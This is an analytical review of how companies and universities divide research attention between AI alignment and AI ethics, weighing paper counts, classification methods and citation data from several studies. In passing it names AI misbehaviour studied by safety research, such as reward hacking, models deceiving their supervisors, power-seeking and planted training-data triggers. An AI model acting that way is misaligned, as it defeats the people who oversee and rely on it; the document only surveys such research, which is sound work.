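# How industry and academia divide their attention between AI alignment and AI ethics

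## What alignment and ethics mean, and what is claimed about them

AI alignment and AI ethics are fields of research on how artificial intelligence can do harm and how to prevent it. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems, the social harms they cause and the moral questions they raise. Both fields took their present shape in the mid-2010s, and both have members in companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government. People who follow AI research often say that companies work on alignment while universities work on ethics, and that academic philosophers are slow to take up new developments in AI. Both claims are hard to check, partly because people use the key terms in several senses.

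### Four terms and their uses

A typical alignment question is why a chatbot trained on human ratings starts to flatter its users, and what change in the training would make it give accurate answers instead. AI safety is a wider field that includes alignment, robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), misuse, and the loss of human control over very capable systems. A safety researcher outside alignment might ask whether an attacker can add doctored examples to the training data to plant a hidden trigger that later makes the model misbehave. An ethics researcher might ask whether a lender's model gives women lower credit limits than men with the same qualifications, and how a woman given a lower limit can contest the decision.

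Responsible AI is the loosest of the four terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it for all technical and social efforts to develop and deploy AI safely, ethically and for the benefit of society. Companies usually use it to mean ethics and sometimes include safety. The search terms for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, are similarly broad, ranging from fairness, ethics and bias to safety, alignment and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). Researchers in this area might study whether product teams use their company's own AI guidelines when they design a feature.

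The meaning of "alignment" varies between authors. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean ensuring that AI systems behave as people intend, often by stating the intention mathematically. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) applies it to developers' work on a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses it most broadly, treating safety and ethics as two tracks within alignment. In public debate, "alignment" often refers to the camp that worries about human extinction. Someone who hears that companies concentrate on alignment may therefore picture work to prevent a catastrophe, when many of the papers could be about getting a chatbot to follow instructions.

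The terms "safety" and "ethics" also cause confusion when people use them too narrowly. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction risks implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it targets. People often reduce "ethics" to a checklist of model defects, but longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, is also a position in moral philosophy, and it motivates much of the alignment camp.

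### Where the two communities came from

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it has to come before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and lead to human extinction. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into an engineering agenda of five problems:

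- A system may damage things that its designers forgot to mention (negative side effects).
- It may score well by exploiting a loophole in its objective (reward hacking).
- Its work may outgrow what people can check (scalable oversight).
- It may try dangerous actions while it learns (safe exploration).
- It may fail when conditions differ from those in training (distributional shift).

Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Critics say this tie made the field ideologically uniform and closed to outsiders. Bo and colleagues say the field later broadened, partly in response to those critics, to include technical AI governance work and system safety, which examines both a machine and the organisation around it.

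AI ethics grew out of the academic fields of ethics of technology, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. It gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms. Researchers interviewed for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) recalled that fairness was not a prominent topic in computer science before 2015, and a professor at a Dutch university had to persuade colleagues that it was a research problem at all.

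AI ethics has had two dedicated conferences since 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who assembled papers from both fields, found that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety researchers often circulate new work as preprints and blog posts, so counting only conference papers captures more of the ethics research than of the safety research.

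### Where the fields overlap

Researchers in both fields want to know why a model produces the output it does. Safety researchers usually call this interpretability and examine the model's internal computations to monitor and control its behaviour. Ethics researchers more often speak of explainability and ask, for example, whether a person refused a loan by a system receives a reason they can act on. Both groups use some of the same methods, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, and counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the input would have altered the result.

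Both fields are also concerned with supervision. Roytburg and Miller note that scalable oversight in safety and accountability in ethics both depend on people who can reliably supervise a complex system. Safety researchers ask how a person can catch a subtle error in work that is too long or difficult to read through, while ethics researchers ask who must answer for the error, in law and inside the organisation.

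The two fields overlap most deeply on values. To align a system with human values, a developer has to choose whose values, which is a moral and political question no matter how technical the training method is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer some evidence of this overlap. They used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. Of the 59 papers that seriously did both, 31% dealt with normative and moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, which means training a model on a learned estimate of human preferences. Each topic appeared in about 10% of the papers that kept to their own field. Both topics were at least as common in the 32 papers that attacked the other field as in the 59, so the fields disagree over value alignment as well as cooperate on it. None of the 59 addressed robustness against attack, a central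 topic in safety research. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the groups are small and a single author assigned the topics without an independent check, but the contrast between moral and purely technical subjects is large enough to take seriously.

Because of these overlaps, every count depends on the rule used to classify borderline papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat everything in the FAccT and AIES proceedings as ethics, whereas Roytburg and Miller sort papers by keywords. A FAccT paper on the internal workings of a language model would count as ethics under the first rule but could count as safety under the second. Individual researchers can be as hard to classify. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists affiliations in both academia (the philosophy department and a software department at Carnegie Mellon University) and industry (Google DeepMind).

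### What each side holds against the other

The dispute drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who work on the present harms of AI objected that the letter shifted attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing.

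Roytburg and Miller call this objection the Distraction Argument. Its proponents argue that talent, money and attention are finite, and that existential risks are improbable while biased and exploitative systems already hurt people, most of all in marginalised communities. They conclude that effort spent on existential risks postpones justice for the people already being harmed. The argument depends on two premises that the other side does not grant. The first is that the two subjects draw on the same pool of resources, an empirical question still in dispute. The second is that catastrophe is very unlikely, and Bristow and colleagues count the dispute over those odds among the roots of the disagreement. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is a real prospect can accept that resources are scarce and conclude instead that working only on present harms is futile. Even if both sides agreed on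 the odds, their values would still differ. Alignment researchers tend to count the interests of everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to the people who now carry the heaviest burdens.

Roytburg and Miller use the term "Scoping Argument" for the opposing criticism, that ethics researchers ask for justice or inclusivity, which an engineer cannot turn into a change in a model's architecture or training. Ethics researchers can reasonably reply that many harms come from institutions and historical inequality, so they look for remedies such as regulation and the participation of affected people in design. An engineer who faults those remedies because they do not fit into a training pipeline has already assumed that the problem is technical. The field has also produced tools that engineers can use directly, including datasheets that document a dataset,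 model cards that describe a model's performance and limits, and audits for bias. The criticism is much weaker against this practical work than against general appeals to justice. Critics of safety research also object to formal methods, because a good benchmark score can stand in for a moral standard that it does not measure, a practice they call "safetywashing".

According to Bristow and colleagues, alignment researchers' chief grievance is that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophic risks without sound arguments and call people who raise them alarmists, so impracticality may not be what they mind most. Bristow and colleagues also report that the two camps agree on a good deal, including that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and that both support many of the same regulations. Plenty of researchers belong to neither camp or agree with parts of each.

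### The two claims in testable form

"Attention" can mean the papers a group publishes, the money it spends, the staff it assigns or the priorities it states. These can differ, since a company might publish little on bias but employ many people to test its products for it. Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep research findings internal, and where they do, counting papers will understate the amount of work being done.

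The first claim, in testable form, is that industry gives a larger share of its attention to alignment than academia does. Strauss and colleagues made the clearest dated statement of it in May 2025, after comparing generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. They wrote that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release, while research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". They studied the safety and reliability of generative models, so their statement does not cover ethics research on topics such as credit scoring or facial recognition. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the point in almost the same words, which suggests that the claim is circulating but adds little evidence for it.

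The common impression was once different. In a Vox article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), Kelsey Piper wrote that the major AI laboratories had ethics teams and that "some (though fewer)" had alignment teams. Piper described which laboratories had teams, while Strauss and colleagues counted papers, so both may have been right. Company priorities may also have changed in the years between.

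Paper counts alone allow three comparisons. Volume is the number of papers on a subject, and share is the proportion of a sector's total output on that subject. Relative specialisation is the ratio of alignment to ethics papers in industry divided by the same ratio in academia, so a value above 1 means that industry leans more towards alignment. Suppose that universities publish 1,000 AI papers in a year, 100 on alignment and 100 on ethics, and that companies publish 500, with 40 on alignment and 10 on ethics. Universities then lead on alignment in both volume, by 100 papers to 40, and share, by 10% to 8%. Yet relative specialisation is 4, because companies publish four alignment papers for each ethics paper and universities publish one. In this example, the testable claim about shares would be false, although the popular saying about who does what would seem roughly right. Relative specialisation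 is unstable when companies publish very few ethics papers, because the ratio grows without limit as that number approaches zero and a few papers can change it greatly.

The second claim is that academic philosophy responds to AI developments more slowly than comparable disciplines do. This is best treated as a common impression, because the closest published complaints are about something else. *We're Not Ready for the AI on the Horizon*, posted on the philosophy news site Daily Nous when GPT-4 was still a rumour, described a "mismatch" between the importance of language models and the amount of attention philosophers gave them. In 2026 the site's editor came closer to the question of speed in an introduction to Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*. He described much of the current activity as "catch-up" with established areas of applied philosophy such as bioethics, but he was comparing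 branches of philosophy, not disciplines. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *Why do you think this work has less value* that almost no professional philosophers collaborate with alignment researchers.

In *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, Koralus (2026), a professor of philosophy and AI at Oxford, gives a possible reason for the slowness. He recalls that graduate students of his generation were wise to hide an interest in AI if they wanted an academic job. His memory alone cannot establish how widespread this pressure was, or whether other disciplines were more welcoming.

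To test the claim, a researcher has to pick a dated event, such as the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and measure how long papers took to respond to it in philosophy and in disciplines with similar publishing habits, possibly law or sociology. Computer science would be a poor comparison because its researchers post preprints within weeks. The lag may also differ within philosophy. A commenter on the Daily Nous post thought that work on privacy and discrimination had come first and that epistemology and the philosophy of language had lagged, perhaps only because capable language models were so new. Another commenter pointed to a preprint on language models by two philosophers, Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. A study that used only journal publication dates would date their response too late.

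## How many papers are published on each

Researchers publish roughly as many papers on ethics as on safety at the main AI conferences. The overall size of either literature is much harder to determine. Published totals for safety range from about 2,300 to about 45,000 papers because they use different definitions of the field and cover different publications. Most of these counts also cover AI safety as a whole, so they are of little use for estimating how many papers are on alignment alone.

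### Safety and ethics at the same conferences

Roytburg and Miller made the most direct comparison, using 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover general AI and machine learning (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), five cover language processing, and three are specialised (FAccT and AIES in ethics, and SaTML in secure and trustworthy machine learning). They kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 (45%) matched only safety terms, 2,959 (46%) matched only ethics terms and 609 (9%) matched both.

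The initial search selected papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The keywords came from surveys of each field, and a graduate researcher from each field checked the lists. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, a third on safety, a third on ethics and a third on neither, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were high, at 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The test probably overstates the search's accuracy, because the labelled safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The results also suggest that the search missed a larger share of ethics papers than of safety papers, in which case ethics has a somewhat larger lead than the final totals show.

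The search left just under 12,000 papers, many of them irrelevant. Roytburg and Miller used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. They instructed it to reject papers that only apply AI to another subject, as well as datasets and surveys that add nothing new to either field. This step removed nearly half of the papers, and about three quarters of those removed came from the language-processing conferences.

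Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 0.925 is the uncorrected rate (111 out of 120), so the real kappa is presumably lower. Even so, the model seems good enough at weeding out irrelevant papers.

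The method is weaker at telling safety from ethics. The model suggested a category for each paper, but Roytburg and Miller based the final label on the share of the paper's matched keywords that were safety keywords. A paper's vocabulary therefore determines whether it counts as pure safety or pure ethics. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about explaining a lender's decisions could get opposite labels just because they use different words.

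The near-equality also depends on the choice of conferences. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. If all of those counted as pure ethics, the other ten conferences would have published 2,874 safety papers and only 1,610 ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also have two collections of almost equal size, 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, but these totals don't measure how much each field publishes. They started with the FAccT and AIES papers and added an earlier safety collection and papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. A longer list of organisations would have produced more safety papers.

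A more recent count covers six conferences: the four general ones, FAccT and AIES. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, puts the number of responsible AI papers they accepted in 2025 at 1,521, up 19% from 1,278 the year before. It divides them into four subtopics, and a paper can belong to more than one:

- security and safety, with 641 papers
- fairness and bias, with 462
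- transparency and explainability, with 405
- privacy and data governance, with 248.

By these figures, there were about 1.4 safety papers for every fairness paper. But many people would also count privacy and some of the work on transparency as ethics, and then ethics could easily have more papers than safety. The title of the report's section, "RAI in Academia", could mislead readers interested in sectors, because the count also includes accepted papers by company researchers.

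### Growth since 2019

The longest yearly series for safety comes from a conference tracker released in 2026. The tracker used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The classes were AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model assigned 2,328 papers (4.2%) to safety.

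The table shows that series alongside two of the AI Index subtopics. The subtopic figures up to 2024 appear in the previous year's edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), which also explains how the AI Index team searched for papers by keyword and then checked them by hand.

| Year | Safety papers in the tracker (three conferences) | Share of all accepted papers | Security and safety in the AI Index (six conferences) | Fairness and bias in the AI Index (six conferences) |
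|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 162 | 57 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 168 | 98 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 215 | 150 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 285 | 169 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 276 | 212 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 521 | 408 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 641 | 462 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The tracker's safety count grew more than eightyfold between 2019 and 2025, while the AI Index count of security and safety papers only quadrupled. The AI Index total was 18 times the tracker's in 2019 but smaller than the tracker's by 2025, even though the AI Index covers twice as many conferences. The most likely explanation is that the AI Index keywords include "adversarial attack" and "security", which match papers from an established line of research on fooling image classifiers and other ordinary models. The tracker's class is meant for frontier systems and misalignment, on which hardly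 anyone was submitting papers to these conferences in 2019. Reuel's keyword list for security also lacks "alignment" and "reward", so a paper on aligning a chatbot could be left out of that subtopic unless it used a word such as "safety".

Fairness papers in the AI Index grew eightfold over the same six years, while security and safety papers grew about fourfold. The ratio of safety to fairness papers fell from 2.8 in 2019 to 1.4 in 2025, with most of the fall before 2022. Both subtopics nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, so that year's jump in safety papers is weak evidence of a turn away from ethics. Security and safety is the fastest-growing subtopic, as Stanford HAI calls it, only in the absolute number of papers added. In percentage terms, privacy grew faster in 2025 (33% against 23%), and fairness grew faster over the whole period.

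Much of this growth reflects the growth of the conferences. The three in the tracker accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and the AI Index total for responsible AI grew 4.6-fold. Stanford HAI finds that responsible AI papers have stayed at around 8% of accepted work at the general conferences since 2019, while the share of safety papers in the tracker rose from 0.3% to 6.1% over the same period. Both can be true if safety research on frontier models grew while older work on attacks and security became a smaller share of papers, but the keywords may also have missed much of the new work.

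The AI Index figures may not be fully comparable from year to year. The 2026 edition shows responsible AI papers from the United States falling from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while those from China rise from 322 to 812. The 2025 edition had put the 2024 figures at 669 for the United States and 268 for China. The US count halved in a year when the overall total rose by 19%, which suggests that the method of assigning papers to countries may have changed, although national output can also change quickly. The country figures do not directly affect the subtopic figures, but they make it less certain that the team used the same procedure every year.

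The tracker's data could settle the comparison between safety and ethics at three of the largest conferences, because a single model classified every paper using both categories. Its makers have reported yearly totals for safety but not for ethics and fairness. They have released their data and code, so another researcher could easily extract the missing totals, but would first need to check a sample of the papers by hand because the makers give no error rate. They adjusted the prompt until the classification seemed fair by their own criteria, and they concede that the border between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy.

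The tracker also sorts its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subdomains, the largest of which are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), resistance to adversarial attack (298) and red-teaming (286). Alignment training and scalable oversight, the two subdomains closest to alignment in the strict sense, together have 621 papers, or 27% of the total. Interpretability can serve alignment as well, but researchers also use it to find bias or simply to understand a model. Using the safety total as a measure of alignment research could therefore overstate it several times over.

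### The broadest definition

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Researchers published about four times as many in 2023 as in 2018, an increase of 312%. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Weighted by citations, safety articles would make up about 3.5% of AI research.

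ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, alignment, explainability and the monitoring of deployed systems. It also includes work on undesired bias, because ETO assumes that developers do not intend what a reasonable outsider would condemn. In ETO's example, a credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race has failed at its intended function, so a paper on the failure is safety research. A paper on a lender's model that gives women lower credit limits, a standard case in AI ethics, would also count.

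ETO's definition mostly excludes philosophical ethics. A paper on how to make a system follow utilitarian values would probably qualify, but one arguing that developers should prefer utilitarianism would not. ETO also leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, and studies of safety research itself. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify even when they discuss AI safety.

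To apply the definition to so many articles, ETO started with a set that staff had labelled by hand. Its team then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, for guessing whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules whose flags were correct at least 74% of the time. The team used these rules to give approximate labels to a much larger set, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its corpus. ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives and that all its totals are estimates.

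Some of the 312% growth may be an artefact of how ETO identified safety articles. ETO gives publication year as an example of the clues its team used to tell safety articles from others. If the rules treated recent articles as more likely to be about safety, the classifier could have learned to label later articles as safety research more often. The other counts also show strong growth, so the direction of the trend is not in doubt.

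ETO's total is much larger than the tracker's mostly because ETO searches the scholarly literature at large, while the tracker covers three selective conferences. The tracker has 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, just under 1% of the papers those conferences accepted. ETO's 2% is only about twice that share, so its broad definition does not by itself explain the difference in totals.

Funders interested in safety research supported both projects. Open Philanthropy, the funder named most often in the acknowledgements of safety papers at the tracker's three conferences, has funded ETO's parent centre. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, paid for the tracker with a grant. This funding may help explain why both projects report safety in detail and neither reports a yearly total for ethics. It is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and both projects explain their methods openly.

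### One paper under five schemes

A hypothetical paper shows how much the count depends on how each field is defined. Suppose a university team finds that a reward model, the part of a chatbot's training system that predicts which answers people will prefer, scores answers in African American English lower than the same answers in standard English. The team retrains the model on a more balanced set of comparisons, and the gap shrinks. The abstract contains the phrases "social bias", "bias mitigation" and "human feedback", and NeurIPS accepts the paper in 2024.

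This is a safety paper on two grounds under ETO's definition, which covers both undesired bias and the specification of rewards. ETO has no ethics category.

The tracker's language model can assign each paper only one class, so a paper about a chatbot that penalises speakers of a dialect would count as either safety or ethics. It would probably go to ethics and fairness if its abstract opened with the people affected, but the same experiment could well go to safety, in the subdomain of alignment training, if the abstract opened with the failure of reward models to capture human preferences.

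The paper matches two ethics keywords ("social bias" and "bias mitigation") and one safety keyword ("human feedback") in Roytburg and Miller's scheme. Its score is therefore one third, which classifies it as mixed. If the paper had used "preference data" instead of "human feedback", it would have scored zero and been classified as pure ethics.

Reuel would fall under fairness and bias, since its keyword "bias mitigation" is on the fairness and bias list and its abstract contains nothing from the security list. One mention of "safety" could put it in both subtopics, if the people who check the papers by hand agreed.

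Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably not have included the paper, because NeurIPS is not one of their two ethics conferences and the team does not work at an organisation they searched for safety papers. They would have counted it as ethics if FAccT had accepted it, and could have counted it as safety if one of the listed company laboratories had written it. This last rule is a serious problem for a comparison of sectors, because the author's employer helps determine which field the paper is counted in.

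Roytburg and Miller found 609 papers that mix safety and ethics, about seven times the difference between their totals for the two fields, so a different rule for classifying these papers could put either field ahead. Classifications also differ for FAccT, a conference devoted to ethics. Roytburg and Miller classified 91% of its papers as safety or ethics, while Stanford HAI found that only 67% of its 2025 papers were about responsible AI.

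### What the counts leave out

Conference counts miss much of the ethics literature because philosophers, lawyers and social scientists publish mainly in journals and books. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their ethics collection leaves out work on the ethics, law and philosophy of AI that appeared elsewhere. ETO searches far beyond conferences, but its definition excludes arguments about what fairness or ethics require. A philosopher's journal article on whether a lender owes applicants an explanation would therefore be missing from all of these totals. This omission matters for both popular claims about academia because it removes a kind of AI ethics that universities produce and almost all of philosophers' work.

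Conference counts also miss safety research that appears only in preprints or on forums such as LessWrong, and the tracker's subdomains suggest how much they miss. The tracker has only nine papers on AI control (methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to) and five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour), although both subjects are active outside conferences.

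Informal work is difficult to include in these counts. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they haven't been peer-reviewed and because many later appear as conference papers, which would then be counted twice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected preprints from organisations' websites but dropped blog posts, which usually lack the standard bibliographic information. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database whose creator was still looking for a good way to include forum posts after releasing it. Anyone who includes posts also has to decide how many short ones equal a paper.

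None of the counts include work that companies keep private, as ETO acknowledges for its own data. Such work could be an internal audit of a product for racial bias or an internal test of whether a model deceives its supervisors. The counts will overstate how much companies specialise in alignment if companies are more willing to publish alignment research than bias audits, and understate it if the reverse is true.

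## What companies publish compared with universities

The largest AI companies concentrate their published safety research on alignment and testing, while leading universities devote a larger share of theirs to ethics and bias. The most direct evidence comes from Strauss and colleagues, whose data end in March 2025. Universities still publish more safety papers overall, and outsiders cannot see the research that companies decide not to release.

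### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, for papers since January 2020 with a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, including blog posts. They did not do this for Meta or the universities. The search produced 9,439 papers on generative AI.

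They then kept the papers that contained at least one of 23 terms, including "bias", "alignment", "risk" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the set. A language model classified 1,178 of the remaining papers as being about safety or reliability and put each into one of eight categories. The working paper names different OpenAI models for this step in different places and gives no error rate, so it is hard to know how reliable the labels are.

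Some of the categories are very broad. Alignment includes making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it covers both papers on getting a chatbot to follow instructions and papers on whether models deceive their supervisors. Testing and evaluation includes ordinary performance benchmarks. *Whose Safety?* (2026), another study that sorts papers into ethics and safety, puts reliability in a separate class so that general improvements to it don't count as safety research.

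Each paper could have only one label, so, as in the conference tracker, the wording of an abstract could decide whether a borderline paper counted as alignment or ethics. If company teams tend to present work on bias as a way to build better models, while university teams start with the people harmed, the study exaggerates the difference between the sectors. Strauss and colleagues themselves give some reason to suspect this, observing that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release.

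For most of the results, credit for each paper was divided among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the universities have 3,578 papers and the companies have 1,527.

### How each group divides its papers

Safety and reliability make up 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. Companies therefore lean somewhat more towards the subject as a whole, but the six universities still published 438 such papers to the companies' 255. (The study's tables are confusing on this point. Two rows labelled "All Generative AI" apparently leave out the safety papers, because the numbers match the totals given elsewhere only when the safety papers are added.)

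Within safety and reliability, company papers cluster in alignment and in testing and evaluation, while ethics and bias is far more prominent at universities. Strauss and colleagues present this split in charts, without a table of exact shares, and the charts omit the numbers for categories with fewer than ten papers. Their remark that ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics is best read as meaning that companies give it very little, since a few company papers would make the literal statement false but barely show on the chart. They have released their code, so another researcher could calculate the relative specialisation of the two groups.

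To find out how much research deals with AI products in use, they also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight areas of risk, whether or not the classifier had labelled the papers safety research. They found 217 university papers (6%) and 67 company papers (4%). The last column of the table shows the number of university papers per company paper.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
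|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| *All generative AI papers* | *3,578* | *1,527* | *2.3* |

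A ratio above 2.3 means that companies give the area a smaller share of their papers than universities do. The gap is large for misinformation, medicine and finance. Companies and universities give about the same share to persuasion and to audits, and companies give twice the share that universities do to factual and coding errors. A chatbot that invents facts is a problem for its maker's sales as well as for the public, so this pattern fits Strauss and colleagues' view that commercial interest shapes what companies study. It fits less well with their broader claim that companies neglect problems in deployed systems, because universities neglect most of these problems nearly as much.

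The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not of their safety papers. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same research group, misleadingly says that 96% of companies' safety outputs stop at concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. If all 67 papers were about safety, they would make up about a quarter of the companies' 255 safety papers. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. When Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify the papers on testing and evaluation, between 15% and 35% were classified as dealing substantively with deployed systems, with little difference between companies and universities.

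Over the period, company papers on alignment and on testing increased quickly while attention to bias declined. Policy and the risks of deployed products were low priorities throughout. The total number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues point to press reports that DeepMind was withholding research for competitive reasons. Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington. The decline in company publishing may also have started earlier. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, finds that the share of empirical papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since.

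Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access* in 2026. It uses the same papers and period, so it adds no information about what companies have published since March 2025.

### Citations

Company papers are cited much more often than university papers. The 1,527 company papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the 3,578 university papers had 78,858, an average of 22. Google DeepMind's papers had 69,453, more than those of the four most-cited universities combined. OpenAI had the equivalent of 64 papers, which averaged almost 280 citations each.

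In safety and reliability research, too, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. Their lead comes mainly from alignment and testing. To check whether choice of topic explained the companies' general advantage, Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic and found that a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

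A few famous papers can dominate citation totals like these. The data appear to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to nearly 31,000. Because it is an alignment paper, omitting it understates the companies' lead in that field.

Citations reflect what other researchers read and use, so they are a poor guide to how a company divides its own effort. They may help explain the popular saying, though, because someone who follows the most-cited work will see company papers on alignment far more often than the number of those papers would suggest.

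### Company research on ethics

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, looked for research on the ethical, social and legal dimensions of AI, which is close to what this report means by AI ethics. They found that most AI companies had published little or no such research, and that the leading companies had published much less than leading universities. Company papers also covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones, and companies' patents rarely cited the responsible AI literature.

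Strauss and colleagues later found a similar imbalance within generative AI. A low average for companies can still hide large differences between them.

More recent evidence suggests that Google, at least, contributes a lot to fairness research. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, Google has the largest share of contributions to general work on fairness among the leading institutions, at 18.6%, followed by Carnegie Mellon at 11.1%. When only first authors count, Google's share drops to 9.6% and Carnegie Mellon's rises to 15.8%. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work, so Google's researchers seem to join fairness projects more often than they lead them. Google is also the largest contributor to research on fairness in language models, with 15.2% of contributions by all authors, which makes it hard to argue that only academics now study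 bias in these systems.

Research on software fairness, a narrower field, looks much more academic. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 studies, of which 82 have only academic authors, 13 have authors from both sectors, and none comes from companies alone. This gives the popular claim only limited support, because universities dominate most AI subjects in the same way. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, which uses OpenAlex data, shows that articles with at least one author at a company were still a small minority of AI articles in 2025. The 14% of fairness studies with authors from both sectors could well be normal for AI research.

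### Company research on safety

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the most detailed account of what companies publish on safety. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or whose first author worked there. To qualify, a paper had to be technical and relevant to large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. The 80 papers that met these criteria were divided as follows:

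- improving human feedback, for example by having one AI system help people judge another's answers: 31 papers
- interpretability: 19
- robustness: 10
- tests for dangerous capabilities: 9
- all other subjects together, including power-seeking, honesty and the removal of dangerous knowledge: 11.

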